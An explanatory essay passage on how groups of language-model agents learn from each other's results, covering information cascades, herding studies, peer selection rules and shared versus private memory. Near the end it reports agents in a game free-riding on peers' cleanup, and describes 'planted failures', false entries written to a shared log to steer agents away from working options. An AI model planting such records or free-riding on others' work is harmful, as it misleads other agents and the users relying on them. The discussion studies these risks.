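3. If the second agent rejects, the third sees two rejections. The first certainly reflects a negative diagnostic and the second probably does, so the third agent should reject the fix even if its own diagnostic is positive.

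If the fix is broken, two rejections occur with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If it works, they occur with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. A positive diagnostic multiplies the first figure by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, giving 0.179 and 0.137. The probability that the fix works is then 0.137 / (0.179 + 0.137), or 0.43, so rejecting it is more likely to be correct.

The third agent would have rejected the fix whatever its diagnostic showed, because two rejections make it 75% likely that the fix is broken and a diagnostic is only 70% reliable. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and does the same calculation, as does every agent after it, in what is called an information cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that an agent stops using its own evidence once the belief it can draw from its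 predecessors is stronger than that evidence.

Two early decisions in favour of the fix start a cascade in the same way. If the first two agents disagree, their decisions cancel and the third decides as if it were the first. After two agents there is a 59.5% chance of a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of a wrong one and a 21% chance of neither, in which case the same odds apply to the next pair. In the long run 0.595 / 0.79, or about 75%, of cascades are correct and about 25% are wrong. Cascades also start early, as the chance that ten agents decide without starting one is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

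An agent that ignored its peers would be right 70% of the time, and watching any number of predecessors raises that to only 75%. The majority verdict of nine diagnostics would be right 90% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that agents who see only one another's choices get less than half the possible benefit of pooling their evidence, however accurate that evidence is.

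A slightly better-informed first agent can make the group less accurate. If the first diagnostic is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, every later agent should always defer to the first. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A team in which the strongest model always writes to the log first could have this problem. The 2021 survey mentions a remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

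All of this assumes that agents see each other's decisions without the evidence behind them. If each agent published its diagnostic, the evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually settle on the right answer. Supporters of a shared record can reply that a good log prevents cascades. A bare entry such as "Don't bother with the upgrade" can start a cascade, but the full test output lets the next agent judge for itself. This is a good answer to the 1992 models, but failures create another problem that remains even when every entry is honest and complete.

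### Why a mistaken rejection lasts

Learners correct their beliefs when they overrate an option, because they keep trying it, but not when they underrate it. Suppose a team's agents believe that clearing a cache fixes most timeouts, when it rarely does. They will keep clearing the cache, see it fail and revise their opinion. If they wrongly believe that it rarely helps, they will stop clearing it and get no evidence that they are wrong.

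Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that even a learner working alone becomes biased against risky and new options if it repeats what has worked. A risky option that is good on average often has a bad first result, and the learner then avoids it and never finds out about the average. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never again sits on one, even a cold one.

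The bias remains even if agents try the suspect option less often instead of dropping it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that take fewer samples of an option they think is inferior. If a log lowers a route's priority after a failure, agents would therefore still tend to underrate that route.

When agents share a record of their results, one agent's unlucky failure may turn the whole group away from a route. If they kept their results to themselves, the others would still try it. This happened to the groups of agents that kept avoiding an option after it had recovered, because their shared report still listed it at zero.

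Some searches allow only cascades of rejection. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of an article submitted to one journal after another. One acceptance ends the process, so the only earlier verdicts a referee can learn about are rejections. A search for a bug fix works similarly, because agents stop looking once a fix passes the tests. The 2021 survey cites human cases with higher stakes, in which patients refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did, and employers treat a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers turned the applicant down.

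Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, because the learner goes back to options that once gave poor results. But some of those options really are bad, and the learner will persist with them too.

### Five attempts instead of one

The library example shows the size of this trade-off. If one visible failure stops everyone, the group gives up on a working route 30% of the time. If five agents try that route without seeing one another's results, and their slips are independent, all five fail only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). On a broken route, though, they make five attempts when one might have been enough.

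The next table uses the same simple model of correlated errors and adds a correlation of 0.56, the figure for leading models acting as judges.

| Failed attempts before the group gives up | Working route lost, independent errors | Working route lost, correlation of 0.56 | Attempts spent on a broken route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 18% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 5 |

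Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt, which cuts the chance of losing a working route from 30% to 9% when errors are independent. Going from three attempts to five lowers that chance by less than three further percentage points. When errors are correlated, the chance is still 17% after five attempts. Hiding agents' results from one another stops them from copying, but it can't remove shared errors that come from running on the same model, so a designer also needs agents that differ.

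Agents can also get these figures while seeing each other's results. Suppose they work in turn, read the log, and abandon a route only after five attempts have failed. They lose a working route just as rarely, and because they stop at the first success, they need an average of only 1.4 attempts when the route works, compared with five. This holds only if reading about earlier attempts does not change how an agent makes its own. If the second agent copies the first one's method, it may also copy the mistake. The case for hiding results therefore depends on how strongly agents follow what they see.

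### Herding among language-model agents

The largest test so far adapts Music Lab, an experiment on people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them into separate "worlds", and only in some worlds could people see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In those worlds, the songs' success was more unequal. It was also harder to predict, because a song could become a hit in one world and do poorly in another.

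Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a version with 168,480 agents on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training, and gave agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It looked at the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

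For each model there were 17 worlds of three kinds:

- **Independent:** one world of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without counts.
- **Weak influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the titles in random order with counts.
- **Strong influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list sorted by them, with the most recommended song at the top.

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. *Divergence* is how much the distribution of recommendations in an influenced world differs from that in the independent world, and is zero if they match. *Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds with the same songs, model and rules. High unpredictability means that the outcome depends heavily on what the first few agents happened to choose.

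Every model diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. On average, models diverged about nine times as far as people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that answer without reasoning first diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and they were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

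The next table shows what best predicted a song's popularity under strong influence. The first column gives the correlation between that popularity and the song's popularity in the independent world. The second gives the correlation between the first 30 agents' recommendations and everyone else's.

| Population | Correlation with independent popularity | Correlation with the first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
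| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning models (average of five) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models (average of eight) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

690 agents running Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did little more than repeat the ranking that the first 30 had set. GPT-5 agents also followed the early agents closely, but those had mostly picked songs that agents liked independently.

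More capable models generally herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. All 13 are now well behind the leading models, which may herd even less.

Capability did not reliably help groups recover from a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world to see whether popularity moved closer to what participants chose independently. Among people, it did in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average rank correlation under strong influence rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Each world ended after 720 agents, so popularity might still have corrected later.

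Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence under strong influence by more than a third, and every model improved. Unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random did not help.

The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the models recommended songs. People also tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, and most models did not. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore come from a habit of starting at the top, so the gap between people and models may be wider than it appears.

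The agents in this experiment saw how popular songs were, not which attempts had failed. No song was the correct answer, so a departure from independent choices was not necessarily a mistake. But an agent could recommend only songs it had selected to read, so a song with few early recommendations attracted few readers and had few chances to gain more. Similarly, a route with an early failure gets few further attempts. Because the counts came without reasons, their closest match in a failure log is a bare tally, such as SearchOS's count of how often something has failed. The experiment does not show whether agents follow a tally of failures as readily as a tally of recommendations.

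### Who sees whose attempts

A designer can also let each agent see only a few peers, so that information spreads slowly. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, describe two earlier studies with conflicting results on whether this helps. In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated groups solving complex problems and concluded that sparsely connected groups can do better because they maintain a wider variety of solutions. In 2012 Mason and Watts tested the idea on people and found the opposite.

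Mason and Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for the spot with the highest payoff. Over 15 rounds, each person saw where three others had searched and what they had earned. The groups differed in how many steps news took to pass between members. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complicated maps. Mason and Watts explained that people copied each other only partly and imprecisely, so the group kept enough variety while news of good spots spread quickly.

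He and colleagues gave the same kind of task to agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the first round, the agents were fully isolated, yet 7,677 of 7,680 picked the exact centre of the map. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the choice of network made a difference of less than three points.

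With random starts, groups whose networks had shorter paths earned slightly more, as they had among people. With the default start, network structure made no reliable difference. The results did not support Lazer and Friedman's prediction that sparse networks would do better on harder maps.

After the first round, the agents copied their neighbours a great deal. They searched within three cells of a neighbour's previous position 77% of the time with the default start and 86% with random starts, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, two agents were on average two or three cells apart on a map 101 cells wide, while people were about ten cells apart.

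The agents also copied less effectively than people did. The correlation between how often a player copied and how much they earned was 0.69 for people, 0.42 for agents with random starts and 0.25 for agents with the default start. He and colleagues also ran a standard statistical search method and gave it the same information. It copied about as often as the default agents and ended with as little variety, but it found the peak in 91% to 99% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map and the version of the method. The language-model agents found the peak in 25% to 54% of games with the default start and 62% to 76% with random starts. Convergence does little harm if it happens at the peak, but the language-model agents often converged before finding it. The experiment tested only one model with one prompt on a simple task, and every agent could see exactly how well each attempt had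 gone.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If designers knew how strongly an agent follows its peers, they could estimate the risk of a cascade before running a whole group. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance if more of those accounts shared the post later.

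Baumann and Starnini first asked a single agent 200 times whether it would share a post, for each post and each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers. The fraction of contacts who had shared the post was not enough to predict the agent's answer. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had, which is the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

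The full measurements let the researchers predict how far posts would spread through the network and how many initial sharers it took to start a large cascade. When they averaged over the number of contacts, they often got both wrong. The predictions worked partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. There would be far more to measure in a log full of explanations.

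The method could still be useful for failure records. A designer could show an agent one, two or five reported failures and measure how often it abandons the route. These results suggest testing with as many peers as the agent will have in practice, since it may react differently to two failures among three peers than to twenty among thirty.

### Private memories

The same argument applies to memories that last from one task to the next. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) argue that agents who share one central memory become more alike, whatever roles they started with, until the group relies on a single strategy. Their alternative, DecentMem, gives each agent a private memory. One part holds records of past work, including who did what and why, and the other holds new ideas the model generates for the current task.

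At each stage, an agent draws at random on either new ideas or past experience. New ideas have a fixed weight of 1, and past experience has a weight *w* that starts at 1 or above and changes with results, so the chance of trying something new is 1 / (1 + *w*). A separate model scores each stage. If past experience led to an improvement, *w* rises by 0.5, and if not, it halves, though never to less than 1. If the agent used a new idea, the rule is reversed, so success halves *w* and failure raises it. After the task, the new ideas are added to the store of past experience.

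An agent's chance of trying something new can become small but never reaches zero, which guards against the hot stove effect. Hao and colleagues prove that an agent can always reach any strategy open to it. The proof assumes the model has some chance of proposing each of these strategies, which may not be true of a model with a blind spot.

Across five small open-weight models and three systems for coordinating agents, DecentMem had the best average accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations. It beat the strongest shared memory by an average of 8.6% in relative terms and used up to 49% fewer tokens. Its advantage was largest in AgentNet, the system with the least fixed division of labour. The table shows the AgentNet results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of reasoning questions and on competition mathematics.

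| Memory | Reasoning questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| Shared (G-Memory) | 62.2% | 16.7% |
| Private, past experience only | 74.3% | 26.7% |
| Private, new ideas only | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| Private, adjustable mix (DecentMem) | 76.2% | 36.7% |

DecentMem makes memory private and also adds a source of new ideas, so its overall lead does not show which change mattered. The third row is more informative because those agents used only past experience and still did better than agents with G-Memory. But the two systems store different things, and ChatDev, another system with shared memory, reached 31.7% on the mathematics problems. A cleaner test would put DecentMem's own records in a shared store. Accuracy also doesn't directly show whether the agents with shared memory had become more alike.

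The fourth row is evidence against extreme independence. Agents that relied only on new ideas did no better than agents with no memory, and on the reasoning questions they scored less than half as much as agents that reused experience. DecentMem's agents still worked together within each task and could see what others had done, so the results support private long-term memories more than they support hiding current attempts.

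### What full independence costs

The main objection to full independence is that agents who cannot see one another's work repeat every dead end. In the earlier example of eight agents, the group spends about three hours more this way than it would if the agents received a warning and believed it. DeLM's pairs of agents, which read a common log as they worked, also beat single agents, so seeing each other's work does not cancel the benefit of a second agent.

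Repeating an attempt teaches little if something outside the agents, such as a blocked website, caused the first failure. Independent attempts are therefore most useful when failures come from agents' own mistakes, but a group often can't tell what caused a failure until one of them tries again.

It also matters whether the group can recognise a success. When a test suite can check each fix, one good attempt among five is enough, even if the other four agree on a different fix. Without such a check, the group has to compare answers or vote, and then agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents reached it separately.

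Banerjee points to a compromise in which the first few people in a queue cannot see anyone else's choice. He shows that people who do not yet know their place in the queue may all agree to this. In the diagnostic example, suppose the first nine agents decide alone and their decisions then become public. The tenth can follow the majority and be right 90% of the time, instead of about 75%. The first nine are each right 70% of the time, so each gives up at most about five percentage points. The group also has to run nine diagnostics before anyone benefits from them, which is a small burden if a diagnostic takes a minute and a large one if it takes a day.

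## The case for agents that choose when and from whom to learn

Supporters of selective social learning would let each agent decide when to look at other agents' work and whose to look at, instead of having a designer show or hide everything for every agent and task. They think an agent that can easily test an idea itself should do so, while an agent that is stuck should look at what its peers have tried, starting with peers whose results have been useful before. On this view, designers should put their effort into making agents good at these decisions.

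For decades, biologists and economists have studied how individuals decide when and from whom to learn. They have explained why copying can be worthwhile for each agent and still leave the group no better off.

### Copying that doesn't raise the average

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes an imaginary species whose members either test their environment, at some loss of fitness, or copy a random member of the previous generation. The same model works for agents. Suppose an agent starts a job each round by choosing between two package servers, only one of which is reliable at any time. It gains 10 points if it uses the reliable server and loses 10 if it uses the other. It can run a test that always identifies the reliable server but deducts 5 points, which leaves it with 5. Or it can use whichever server a random peer used in the last round, with no deduction. Each round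 there is a 20% chance of a reset, after which either server is equally likely to be the reliable one.

Every copied choice traces back to one agent's test, perhaps through several other copiers, and is useful only if no reset has happened since that test. If a share *p* of agents copy, each copier earns 10 × 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p) on average.

| Share of agents that copy | Copier's average | Tester's average | Group's average |
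|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Agents that do whatever earns them the most points will keep switching to copying until 75% of them copy. At that point the group earns 5 points per agent, the same as if copying were impossible. The group would earn more if only half of the agents copied, but each further agent that switches earns more for itself and leaves staler information for the rest. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (2017) finds the same pattern in a *bandit*, a game in which players repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. Copiers' earnings fell towards zero as their share of the group rose.

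Rogers's copiers cannot tell a good choice from a bad one, and they never go back to testing. A visible failure lets an agent recognise a bad choice and start testing again. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022), Enquist and colleagues showed that "critical social learning" beats both pure copying and pure individual learning. A critical learner copies first and investigates for itself if the copied behaviour disappoints. The 2022 paper adds that copying raises a group's average fitness only if it makes individuals' own learning easier or more accurate. A good failure record could do that, because an agent that knows which options are broken has fewer left to test.

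### A tournament that copying won

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues ran a computer tournament of learning strategies, which they describe in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). There was a cash prize, and the payoffs changed over time. As NEJM Clinician summarises the rules, each entry had three possible moves:

- **Innovate:** try one of 100 possible behaviours and learn what it pays.
- **Observe:** watch a behaviour that another player is using and learn what it pays.
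- **Exploit:** use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, got nearly all its information by observing and gave older information less weight. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did well even when innovating took no more time than observing.

Copying did better in the tournament than in Rogers's model because players usually exploited the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw that behaviour rather than a random one. A log of failures lists behaviours that peers gave up, not the best ones they knew. The tournament is therefore better evidence for copying what successful peers still do than for reading such a log.

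The winner's discounting also applies to failures. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) built a rule inspired by discountmachine. Each round, the rule moves the agent's estimate of an untried option 5% closer to the average of its estimates, so after 14 rounds an old failure counts about half as much as a new one. The agent looks at a peer after a payoff that differs surprisingly from its estimate, after 20 rounds without looking, and occasionally at random. In a bandit with effectively unlimited options, agents that followed this rule earned more when they could see their peers' choices and payoffs.

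### Free-riding on other agents' tests

Public results can discourage testing even when they are fresh and accurate. Bolton and Harris (1999) point out in *Strategic Experimentation* that whoever runs a test bears the burden of it, while everyone learns from the result. Each player is therefore tempted to wait for someone else to run it.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a case much like the library upgrade. Each player divides its time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good risky option pays out at random times and a bad one never does, so each stretch without success makes all players more pessimistic.

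If the players cooperate, they should give up on the risky option when the probability that it is good falls to

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where *N* is the number of players, *s* is the safe payoff, *g* is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the rate at which players discount the future divided by the rate at which a good option pays out.

If μ = 1 and a good option yields twice as much as the safe one, a lone agent should give up on an option once the probability that it is good falls to 1/3. Eight cooperating agents should continue until the probability falls to 1/10, because all eight would benefit from a success. But Keller and colleagues show that if the eight agents each care only about their own payoff and all follow the same strategy, they give up at 1/3, like a lone agent.

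The difference is large for an option that starts with a 0.6 probability of being good. Self-interested agents abandon it 33% of the time when it is in fact good, compared with 7% for cooperating agents. (The starting odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds at 1/3 are 0.5, and the chance that a good option has produced no success by then is 0.5 / 1.5. The second figure comes from the same calculation with odds of 1/9.)

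Bolton and Harris also identify an opposite effect, in which a player may test more now to get its peers testing sooner, since it will learn from their results. This encouragement disappears in Keller and colleagues' model, where the first success settles the question and later tests by others add nothing. Taking turns helps in that model, and the group learns faster when players more evenly share the tests that have become costly to run.

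A company that owns all the agents can reward them for the group's result, which removes their reason to free-ride. The problem is harder when agents work for different users, as on the shared computing cluster where each user's agents ran into the same pitfalls. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) reports that experiments with people give the theory mixed support, although several found that people explore less in groups.

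### A rule for choosing options and peers

An agent that decides for itself needs some way to weigh what has worked against what it has barely tried. The *upper confidence bound* rule scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, use this version:

score = average payoff + √(ln t / n)

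Here *t* is the number of choices the agent has made so far and *n* is the number of times it has tried this option.

Suppose clearing a cache has fixed 12 of 20 bugs and upgrading a library has fixed two of four. Adding each option's average and bonus gives 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 for the cache and 0.50 + 0.89 = 1.39 for the upgrade, so the agent should try the upgrade next despite its lower average. If upgrades keep working half the time, the rule switches back to the cache after about ten more upgrades. A failure lowers an option's average, but its bonus slowly grows while it goes unused, so the agent eventually tries it again, which guards against the hot stove effect.

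Jha and colleagues apply the rule at two levels. The agent first chooses a source, which is either itself or one of its peers, using the score

(S + m) / (N + 1) + √(2 ln T / (N + 1))

where *S* is the total payoff it has seen from that source, *N* is how often it has chosen the source, *m* is a starting guess, and *T* is the number of source choices so far plus the number of agents. The starting guess is slightly higher for the agent itself, so it begins with some bias towards working alone. If it chooses a peer, it adds that peer's latest choice and payoff to its own estimates. It then uses the ordinary rule to pick an option. A peer's poor result lowers the agent's estimate just as its own would, so the rule learns from visible failures as well as successes.

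### Language models with the same information

Jha and colleagues compared this algorithm with language models in a bandit with 25 options, ten agents and 100 rounds. Each option's payoff varied randomly around a fixed average. Every round, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and payoff before choosing an option. Each agent earned only its own payoffs. It had 4,096 tokens for reasoning in each round. Unused tokens did not carry over, and an agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

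Over the 100 rounds, the two-level algorithm earned 25.7 more reward per agent than the same kind of rule without access to peers, mainly because it found good options sooner. The advantage also appeared across 100 simulated environments. A simple rule could therefore learn from peers' results.

The language models did not show a comparable gain. The table compares groups that could watch peers with groups of the same model that could not. The first column gives the difference in reward per round once both groups had used the same number of tokens, and the ± figures are standard errors.

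| Model | Reward per round at equal cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% ± 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% ± 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% ± 7.8 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences at equal token use is statistically significant, and the only significant change in reward per token is GPT-OSS-20B's drop. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward as they did alone but tended to use more tokens.

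When GPT-OSS-20B agents used a copied option and had one of their own to compare it with, the copied option was better on average 93.2% of the time. However, once the agents could see their peers' good options, they concentrated on those and stopped trying others. Copying usually helped the agent that did it, but the group made fewer discoveries worth copying, much as Rogers's model predicts.

Some agents also used up their budget while considering whether to watch peers and which ones to watch. Qwen agents that could watch peers chose an option in only 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for those working alone.

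Jha and colleagues tried to repair each problem separately, treating solo groups in the same way for comparison:

- **Protected execution** reserved half of each agent's tokens for choosing an option. Qwen's completion rate rose by 19.5 percentage points.
- **Independent search** blocked looking at peers in a random 15% of cases and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS-20B groups then used a wider range of options.

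Protected execution and independent search both worked as designed, but neither made groups that watched peers reliably better than groups whose agents worked alone. With protected execution, Qwen and Ministral gained slightly from watching peers, while GPT-OSS-20B still did worse. Independent search raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 per round when agents worked alone but by only 0.33 when they could watch peers, partly because more of the watching agents then ran out of tokens. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents also need to weigh peers' options properly against their own.

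Agents can search narrowly without earning less in the short run. In the bandit with effectively unlimited options, all three models discovered fewer options for themselves when they could watch peers, yet GPT-OSS-20B earned about 0.8 more per round. This gain almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, though the estimates for both conditions are uncertain. A group that stops exploring may do well until the options it favours stop paying well.

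### Copying skills that agents can improve

Agents can build on one another's work, which a bandit doesn't capture because its options never get better. In their second experiment, Jha and colleagues gave agents *skill files*, written procedures that an agent reads before a task and can revise. The tasks came from IFBench, which tests whether a model can follow several exact instructions at once. Groups of five agents spent 49 rounds improving their skills on 100 practice examples, and the researchers then tested the skills on 200 new examples. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, re-evaluate one or do nothing. In some groups, it could also copy the skill a peer had just used, along with that skill's practice score.

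GPT-OSS-120B copied skills in 36% of rounds and used a third fewer tokens for learning, but its accuracy did not improve. Part of the saving came from the experiment's design, because an agent had to evaluate each new revision on all 100 practice examples but could copy a skill without evaluating it. GLM-5.3-Flash copied in only 8% of rounds. Its accuracy averaged 1.3 percentage points higher than that of solo groups during learning, but the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. With equal token use, neither model performed clearly better than when working alone.

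The agents did build on copied work. By the end, 83% of GPT-OSS-120B's skills and 57% of GLM's had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. But few original ideas survived. Every group started from the same skill file, so Jha and colleagues could trace each final skill back to the first revision it came from. In solo groups, the five final skills came from about five separate first revisions. When agents could copy, the five skills came from an average of 2.3 first revisions with GLM and just one with GPT-OSS-120B. If that revision contained a mistake, all five agents could have inherited it.

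The timing of copying also mattered. GLM agents had mostly copied early, so Jha and colleagues tested whether this was why they learned faster. They assigned each agent exactly four copies, either all in the first ten rounds or spread across the run. Agents with spread-out copies finished 2.4 points above those with early copies and 3.0 points above solo agents. In the early condition, 21% of the copied skills were still the common starting file, compared with 4% in the spread-out condition, which suggests that an agent that copies too early may learn nothing new from its peers.

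Simple rules again did well when Jha and colleagues let either the two-level algorithm or a random draw decide when to copy and from whom. Both used 76% to 78% fewer tokens for learning than a strong solo method, and their final accuracy stayed within about one point of it. Choosing peers by their record did not clearly beat choosing them at random, because copying had already spread the best skills so widely that peers' scores were nearly identical.

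When choosing peers for themselves, both models tended to copy from those at the top of the list, whose scores were no better than the others', so their choices did not look selective. Because the list's order never changed, the experiment cannot show whether position caused this preference.

### Settling on one peer too early

Choi and colleagues tested the choice of peer in isolation. An agent had to give each of 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent did not know this. Before each choice, it saw how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right, along with a reminder that it might have tried one of them too little.

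Over 30 runs, the upper confidence bound rule mostly favoured peer A while still trying peer B. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. Two peers this similar are hard to tell apart in 50 questions, so some mistakes are understandable. But Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with peer A even in a version where A was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models in several settings, though still much less evenly than the rule.

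In another test, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B different kinds of help as it chose between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Help given to the agent | Runs locked in to the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Peers' records only | 50.0% |
| The formula, for the agent to calculate | 23.3% |
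| Scores from an external calculator | 0% |

The model could act on the scores but not reliably produce them. This is encouraging for designers, since software can calculate the scores with little compute and leave the rest to the model.

In a more realistic experiment, GPT-5 and three small models answered difficult science questions, and each agent chose whom to consult before revising its answer. GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. Choi and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B an arbitrary early favourite, but their accuracy figures suggest it was a reasonable first choice. It initially got 35% of answers right, compared with 28% and 10% for the other two small models. But after consulting its peers, Mistral-7B, the weakest model at the start, improved from 10% to 47%, while Qwen2.5-7B slipped to 33%. GPT-5 hardly ever looked at Mistral-7B again, so it could not notice the change.

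Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, applies a form of the upper confidence bound rule to features of each peer, including its past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's own and from the rest of the group's. After a learning phase, agents using MACE averaged 57.6% on the science questions, compared with 46.0% when the models chose for themselves and 43.9% when they consulted peers at random. MACE needs feedback on which answers are correct while it learns, so it suits tasks where the results can be checked.

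### Training and stronger models

Jha and colleagues kept their models' weights fixed, so their results show how well existing models choose without further training. Researchers had already trained simpler agents to use social cues, for example in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Ndousse, Eck and colleagues. Those agents learned by trial and error and were not language models.

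Some research suggests that agents could learn this skill from ordinary rewards. Researchers have described at least 26 strategies that people use for learning from others, such as copying the majority or copying the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that one general process, learning which features of a situation predict a reward, can explain key parts of this collection. MACE learns in a similar way, but it trains a small separate rule, not the language model. The rule it learned on one set of research questions also beat the alternatives on a different set without further adjustment.

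If training rewards each agent only for its own results, the agent could learn to copy more and explore less, since that often benefits the individual. Rewarding the group's result would give agents a reason to keep exploring, but it would also make it harder to tell which agent's exploration had helped.

Stronger models might also choose better without special training. The three models in Jha and colleagues' bandit experiment were small, with 14 to 20 billion parameters, and even the larger ones in the skill-file experiment are well behind today's leading models. Among the three bandit models, however, greater ability did not help. GPT-OSS-20B, which earned the most when working alone, also lost the most when it could watch peers.

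Choi and colleagues repeated their science test with a stronger group of models (GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano). When the models chose for themselves, they came within 4.3 points of MACE, compared with 11.6 points in the mixed group. But the choice matters less when peers have similar ability, so the smaller gap doesn't show that stronger models choose better.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models for free-riding. Teams of five agents collected apples that grew only while somebody kept a shared river clean. Cleaning took time and earned nothing directly. Over five rounds, in nearly every model's teams, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. GPT-6 Sol teams cleaned less in later rounds and earned less as a result. One agent noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept their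 cleaning and earnings high, though they too shared the work less evenly over time. In a team of five different models, the Claude agent kept cleaning after two others had almost stopped, and it earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

Cleaning a river produces no information, so this is only indirect evidence about how such models would share the work of testing. But agents in the game also had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Claude Opus 5.5 agents watched which tools the others were using and picked different ones that complemented them. Agents that similarly used a peer's attempts to decide what still needed trying could learn from one another without all settling on the same option.

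## The case for treating reported failures as unverified

If agents avoid whatever a shared log lists as failed, anyone who can write to the log can turn them away from an option that works. A software company might want coding agents to avoid a rival's library. A user of a shared computing cluster might want other people's agents to stay out of the fastest queue. An agent that earns rewards only for its own results could gain by keeping a good option to itself. The incentive to corrupt failure records grows as agents rely on them more. Supporters of this position therefore want agents to treat each reported failure as a claim that may need testing.

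A false or staged report of this kind is a *planted failure*. Honest agents also misread their output or draw the wrong lesson from a real failure, and the same checks would catch some of those mistakes. But an attacker will usually choose to discredit an option that works.

### Why a planted failure lasts

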